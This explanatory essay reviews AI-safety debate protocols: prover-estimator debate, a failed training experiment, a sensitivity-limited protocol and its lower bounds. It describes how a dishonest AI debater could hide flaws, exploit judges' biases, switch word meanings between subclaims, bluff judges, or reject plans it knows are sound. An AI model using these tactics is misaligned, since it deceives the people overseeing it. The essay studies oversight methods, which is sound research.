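Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions divide into those that depend precisely on every part, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as much of science does. A computer could check the first kind, and prover-estimator debate could handle the second. Plans often mix the two. A program can confirm that a schedule leaves enough hours for each task, but the schedule depends on guesses about how long the tasks will take. If one late task would ruin the plan, its success depends on every one of those guesses.

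Safety also depends on the human judge's behavior in the last round. In the discussion of the 2025 post, a commenter asked what would happen if people consistently overestimated the probability of positive-sounding claims. The proposer writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate toward claims that people misjudge. The critic would then have to disagree with the human or contradict its own earlier estimates, and would lose points either way. Irving agreed that such biases are a serious problem. The protocol is meant to reproduce what people would conclude if they examined every branch of the argument, and biased people could still reach the wrong conclusion after examining them all.

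UK AISI also points out that a proposer can use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. It might defend one step of a relocation plan by taking "full load" to mean the load on an ordinary night, and another step by taking it to mean the load on New Year's Eve. Each subclaim is true in its own sense, and a human who sees only the last one will not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination was meant to catch this kind of ambiguity in the physics debates, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

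### Whether this solves the problem of obfuscation

Barnes praised the technical work when Brown-Cohen and Irving presented it in June 2025, but found the paper's title, with its phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading. Barnes also did not think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Irving replied, "I agree with this!"

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's safety case sketch, asked why. He suggested that if obfuscated arguments now threatened only completeness, most people who knew about the problem should change their minds considerably. Barnes answered that the problem had always been completeness, meaning getting honest arguments accepted, and did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

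The disagreement comes partly from people's different starting assumptions. The theorem matters to someone who thought a dishonest debater could always win by hiding a flaw, because it shows that rules can remove the reward for hiding one without requiring the critic to find it. It is much less useful to an overseer who wants to approve good long plans, because the protocol gives those plans little reward if they depend on every step.

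Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish long arguments where the debaters would quickly know which part was wrong if there were a flaw from those where they would have no idea where to look. A judge could then trust long arguments of the first kind even if they depended on every step. The definition of stability does not draw this distinction, because it considers only how the main claim depends on the subclaims, not what the debaters know about them.

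Barnes also commented that the 2025 definition ruled out conjunctive arguments, which fail if any part fails. The corrected definition allows them, but only with the small payoffs calculated above. Barnes argued that debates should be judged by how quickly they produce evidence about which side is dishonest. A 128-step chain is still a hard case by that standard.

Irving added that the proposer must know the right answer to each of its subclaims. Otherwise, mathematical tricks could turn almost any argument into a stable one made of claims that nobody can answer. A planner would not meet this condition if it had good reason to trust its plan as a whole but could not say whether each part would work.

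Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different, equally correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural. Judging a research plan often involves the same kind of taste.

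### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. They used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that often run to several thousand words. The proposer had to defend the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and were then trained separately. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

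Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each claim. In every iteration, the researchers trained the critic to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, measuring its errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. They updated the proposer by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, because in theory the critic should adapt faster than the proposer.

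Neither side clearly learned. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without an upward trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their critics' errors still varied widely, and their proposers' rewards stayed near zero. The largest version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

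A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The proposer's first subclaim did not capture the original claim, and its next subclaim had little to do with the first. The critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. When a subclaim has no logical connection to the claim it is supposed to support, the judge's answer to the subclaim does not help determine whether the original claim is true.

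Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not automatically produce something that models can learn through ordinary training. They call the failure structural, not just a result of model size, but say it does not refute the protocol. Their experiment cannot clearly separate these explanations. The proposer was updated once every five iterations, so it received only about twenty updates in the main run, and its behaviour barely changed. That is too little training to show that the incentives made its behaviour worse. Models of this size are also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which might write coherent subclaims from the start.

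The results still point to a practical difficulty. The theory assumes that the proposer can break a claim into relevant subclaims, but this training didn't directly reward it for doing so. Guan and Hou suggest first making sure that the judge's answers are reliable, then training the critic on a fixed set of good subclaims, and only then training both sides together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a simpler use of the idea, in which both models read an argument step by step and researchers compare the probabilities they assign to each step being true.

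The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, because the researchers kept the debates short to save computation and did not create any arguments with hidden flaws. Their models failed at the easier task of debating ordinary reading questions, so it is still unknown whether a capable critic could learn to spread its doubt over an argument as the theory requires.

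## Letting the critic reject a plan that depends on too many steps

In prover-estimator debate, the critic needs probabilities that the proposer cannot fault, and nobody has yet trained a critic to find them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen in October 2026, presents a newer protocol that requires less of the critic. The critic either wins immediately by showing that the proposer's case would collapse if a few subclaims were wrong, or picks a subclaim at random and continues the debate there.

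### The rules

Before the debate, all sides agree on a rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. They also set the number of levels, *d*, and a limit ρ on how sensitive the proposer's case may be. Each level then has three steps:

1. The proposer splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. If the agreed rule turns these answers into something other than what the proposer said about the current claim, the proposer loses.
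2. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random, with higher odds for subclaims that matter more to the result. This becomes the current claim.

After the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and the proposer wins if the human agrees with its answer.

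Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has finished a social science project and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. The agreed rule is that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The proposer says that two thirds of the papers meet this condition. If the assumption is not justified, the true share is at most half, so the proposer must be wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. The critic draws one paper at random from the two thirds, and the chance that the proposer was wrong about it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

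Suppose instead that the proposer says 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single wrong answer would overturn the majority. A critic that checks one of the 50 at random may have only a 2% chance of finding a wrong answer, and would have to check all 50 to rule one out. Under the new rules, the critic can object that the case is too sensitive, and it wins even if all 50 papers support the assumption.

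The critic has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but unlike the critic in the 2018 protocol, it doesn't need to know which paper the proposer got wrong.

### How to measure sensitivity

The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if the main answer would flip when the proposer's answers to exactly those subclaims were wrong. The fractional block sensitivity is the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping, when fractions of blocks also count. As a linear program, it is

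the maximum of Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*,

where no weight *w*(*B*) is negative and the blocks that contain any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

A second linear program has the same value and gives the critic its odds. It puts the weights on the subclaims:

the minimum of Σ *t*(*i*) over all subclaims *i*,

where no weight *t*(*i*) is negative and the subclaims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1. The critic draws each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

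Suppose a city needs two of its three phone carriers to work, and the proposer says that all three will. Any two carriers form a sensitive block. In the first program, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives each carrier a total of exactly 1, and the three weights sum to 1.5. In the second, a weight of 1/2 on each carrier gives each pair a total of 1, and the weights again sum to 1.5. The critic should therefore pick one of the three carriers with equal probability. If fewer than two carriers will work, the critic picks a failing one with probability at least 2/3.

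*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that using only whole numbers gives two older measures. The first program then counts how many complete blocks fit without overlapping, and the second counts how many subclaims someone has to check to be certain of the result. When the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, the first count is 3 and the second is 50, while the fractional value is about 3.9. A single draw has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim, although certainty would require checking 50 papers.

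The calculation can be difficult. Ten subclaims have 1,023 possible blocks, but 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10^29. For large arguments, the critic needs a rule with a simple structure, such as a majority vote.

### What the critic can guarantee

Suppose the proposer's main answer is wrong but passes both checks. The subclaims the proposer got wrong must then form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the main answer. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the critic draws one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each level, so over *d* levels the critic catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−*d*).

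With a limit of 4 and three levels, the chance that one debate catches a false claim is 1/64. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of catching it can run the debate 191 times. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take 970,299 human judgments.

An honest proposer always wins if it knows the right answer to every subclaim and can keep its arguments below the limit. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides because each side's guarantee holds whatever the other does. The term is slightly imprecise for the critic, since a critic that knows which subclaim is false does better by picking it than by choosing one at random.

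The new guarantee covers each individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate concerns averages over many questions. An overseer could therefore use repeated debates to decide whether to carry out a particular plan. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable, though they ran no experiments. The reward for honesty can still be small. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a lying proposer may win 63 of 64 debates.

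The theorem also assumes that the human's answer in the last round is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study what happens when human checkers make mistakes. In their example, a conference organiser checks an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and has a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. Each further check makes the organiser less likely to accept a bad schedule, but it also adds another chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake.

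This could cause many false rejections in repeated debates. Suppose the human wrongly rejects 1% of true claims in the last round, and the overseer rejects any plan whose proposer loses a single debate. If the errors are independent, a sound plan has a 15% chance of surviving 191 debates. The overseer could tolerate a few losses, but would then need more debates to catch false claims as reliably.

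### Why better rules would not help

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. In such a protocol, the AIs and the judge can ask a person for a verdict on a claim, but know nothing about how people reach their verdicts.

The proof favors the overseer by assuming that the critic is honest, works with the judge, and sees the whole tree of subclaims from the start. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then after *m* human judgments the chance of accepting a true claim can exceed the chance of accepting some false one by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. The critic and judge therefore need at least 0.9ρ^*d* judgments to be right 95% of the time on both true and false claims. For a plan with ten necessary stages of ten necessary steps each, that means at least 90 judgments to check 100 steps.

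However the critic and judge spread their checks over the claims, some set of errors would reverse the result but rarely be checked. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom of the tree are all different. If ten steps depended on the same question, one judgment would settle all of them.

This limit applies to finding a flaw, which is much harder than reading a debate in which someone has already found it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate after inspecting very little of the transcript. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the right answer, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits. But the debaters must already have found the best moves.

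### What the measure says about plans

The definition applies directly to plans. Suppose a plan has *n* parts and succeeds if at least *k* of them work, and the proposer says that all of them will. The smallest sensitive blocks then have *n* − *k* + 1 parts, and the sensitivity is

*n* / (*n* − *k* + 1).

The table applies the definition to five kinds of plan. The last column assumes that each part works 95% of the time and that failures are independent.

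| Plan | Sensitivity | Chance that one draw exposes a bad plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all needed | 10 | at least 10% | 60% |
| Ten parts, any one can fail | 5 | at least 20% | 91% |
| Ten parts, any two can fail | 10/3 | at least 30% | 99% |
| Ten stages with two alternative routes at each | 10 | at least 10% | 98% |
| Two separate ten-step routes, either of which is enough | 10 | at least 10% | 84% |

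If all ten steps are needed, the critic can do no better than pick one at random to check, and it has to check all ten to be sure that none is bad. If the plan can still succeed after any two steps fail, the sensitivity falls to one third of what it was, because a bad plan must then have at least three bad steps for the critic to find.

Alternative routes make a plan much more likely to succeed but do not lower its sensitivity. The plan with two routes at each of its ten stages fails if both routes at any one stage fail, so each stage's pair of routes is a sensitive block. These ten blocks do not overlap, so the sensitivity is at least 10. Giving each of the twenty routes a weight of 1/2, for a total of 10, shows that it is no higher. With a third route at every stage, the sensitivity would still be 10.

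Under this measure, both routes at a stage can fail together. This is reasonable if both use the same cable, as a city's old and new emergency call centres might. If the routes are independent, their independence does not lower the plan's sensitivity. Spare parts that can replace any failed part do lower it, but few plans have such spares. In a call centre, for example, an extra phone line cannot replace a missing dispatcher.

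Adding a crucial step, one that must work, to the ten-part plan that still works if any two parts fail raises the sensitivity only from 3.3 to 4.3, because the critic can give the crucial step three times the weight of any other part. Each draw then has at least a 23% chance of exposing a bad plan. If the critic weighted all eleven parts equally, the chance of drawing a bad crucial step would be only 9%.

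This matters because plans often have such a step. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one point where an error could ruin the result. Its example is an AI that first explains what the problem means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the AI has misunderstood the problem, the evidence does not help.

The limit ρ applies to each split separately, so a proposer can still defend a plan with more than ρ necessary steps by dividing it into stages. With a limit of 4 and three levels, it can split a plan into four stages, each stage into four parts and each part into four steps. This allows 64 necessary steps, but the critic's chance of reaching a single bad one is again only 1/64. A plan with 100 necessary steps does not fit unless the judge can assess several steps at once. The overseer in effect caps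 a plan at ρ^*d* necessary steps, and can raise the cap by running more debates.

### Turning sound plans away on purpose

A critic can say "too many things must go right" about almost any long plan, so the objection usually carries little weight. Here it has a precise meaning, and a computer can check it from the agreed rule and the proposer's answers. A critic therefore cannot win with it by bluffing or using emphatic language, as the trained critics in the MATS and Google DeepMind experiments did. The critic has no other way to persuade anyone until the human judges the last claim.

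The calculation is correct only if the agreed rule is correct. If a proposer says that any eight of ten parts are enough when the plan needs all ten, the sensitivity appears to be 3.3 instead of 10. Li and colleagues therefore require that people can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer for the subclaims in question. They allow the rule to reject a breakdown that may be correct but is hard to verify, so it would reject some sound plans. The requirement may be difficult to meet for a plan with repairs and fallbacks, because it is often hard to say which combinations of failures would make such a plan fail.

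Li and colleagues defend the limit as a natural restriction on arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgment. They think people should distrust an argument that relies on such judgments at every step and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Small doubts compound over many steps, so an overseer who approves a fifty-step plan because each step looks fine may well have misjudged at least one.

The limit also has a practical justification, because a judge who cannot tell long honest arguments from the obfuscated ones that Barnes and Christiano described cannot accept the first kind without accepting the second. UK AISI thinks the reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* would also apply to improved protocols, which could include this one.

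The sensitivity measure counts necessary steps but doesn't account for their reliability. A plan with fifty necessary steps that each work 99.9% of the time succeeds 95% of the time, but its sensitivity is 50. A plan that needs eight of ten parts, each of which works 60% of the time, succeeds only 17% of the time, but its sensitivity is 3.3. The first plan can lose before anyone examines a step, while the second easily passes the sensitivity check and the critic then has to expose it by drawing a bad part. Mathematical proofs and routine procedures often have many necessary steps that are each close to certain, and the argument about fuzzy judgment does not apply to them.

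The critic can also use the objection against a plan it knows to be sound, and a critic rewarded for winning will do so whenever it can. Barnes hoped for an exception for long arguments in which the debaters could quickly find any flaw, but the new rules do not make one. If the structure is too sensitive, the critic still wins, even when it could have checked the whole plan quickly.

Over many rounds of training, proposers would learn to avoid delicate plans. Some plans would become safer, with more spare capacity and longer deadlines. Others might become less ambitious, or more expensive because the proposer added parts only to lower the sensitivity. Extra evidence also makes an argument longer. In the discussion of the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes pointed out that stability trades off against compactness.

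### Ways past the limit

Since the proof treats human judgment as a black box, a better protocol would have to exploit something about how people judge. Real verdicts on different claims are connected, whereas in the proof a person's verdict on one claim gives no information about their verdict on any other. For example, an engineer who distrusts a manual on one point will probably distrust it on others. A critic that understood such connections might know where to look for a flaw. Li and colleagues also wonder whether a critic could exploit the proposer's computational limits, but they do not know how.

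Several people could judge each step, with the majority deciding, as Chen and colleagues suggest for making a computation robust. This protects against individual mistakes, but it does not reduce the work of checking a chain of necessary steps. If three people judge each of ten necessary steps, the result can be wrong only if two of them misjudge the same step. The sensitivity, now counted over thirty verdicts, rises from 10 to 15. With more people per step, it approaches 20. UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges, so a majority may make the same mistake.

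Chen and colleagues get a much stronger result when the judge's answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. In their protocol, a single AI encodes all the questions in its argument in one polynomial and all the answers in another. It commits to both with a cryptographic method that prevents later changes. The verifier picks a random point and checks that the two polynomials match there. If any answer is wrong, they fail to match at almost every point, because two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a limited number of points. So one query is enough, even if the conclusion depends on every step.

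But the random point will almost never correspond to a real question, so the judge's answers must extend to such points as a polynomial of low degree. A database can be extended this way, which means the method might suit a plan whose steps depend on looking things up, such as whether every address in the city appears in the dispatch system. But a person has no answer to a question that lies between two real ones. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that such methods could work for human judgment, because someone would essentially have to read the code behind that judgment. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards covering any judge whose answers a simple machine learning model could learn.

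*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn how the judge decides. They start with a set of possible judges that includes the real one, debate a series of questions, and learn from each verdict. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives along the way, whereas Li and colleagues count the judgments needed to settle one claim. The results show what becomes possible when debaters know something about the judge in advance, but they do not overturn the limit, because they measure something different.

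One result is that debaters can learn faster by cooperating. In a constructed example, the possible judges agree on the right answer to every question except one. Cooperating debaters give at most one wrong answer, while opposed debaters can be wrong half the time because each aims to win the judge's verdict rather than give the right answer. A cooperating critic would have no reason to use the sensitivity objection against a plan it knew to be sound. But it might also have no reason to expose a proposer that lied, and the proof assumes that both debaters want the right answer.

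Learning from a judge is also sensitive to the judge's errors. Suppose the debaters would make at most *D* mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, the total number of mistakes is roughly *D* + *k*. In debate, it can grow in proportion to *k* × *D*, because the debaters see only verdicts and never find out which of their answers were right. Even if bluffing critics fool the judge only occasionally, its verdicts could therefore mislead the debaters about many later questions.
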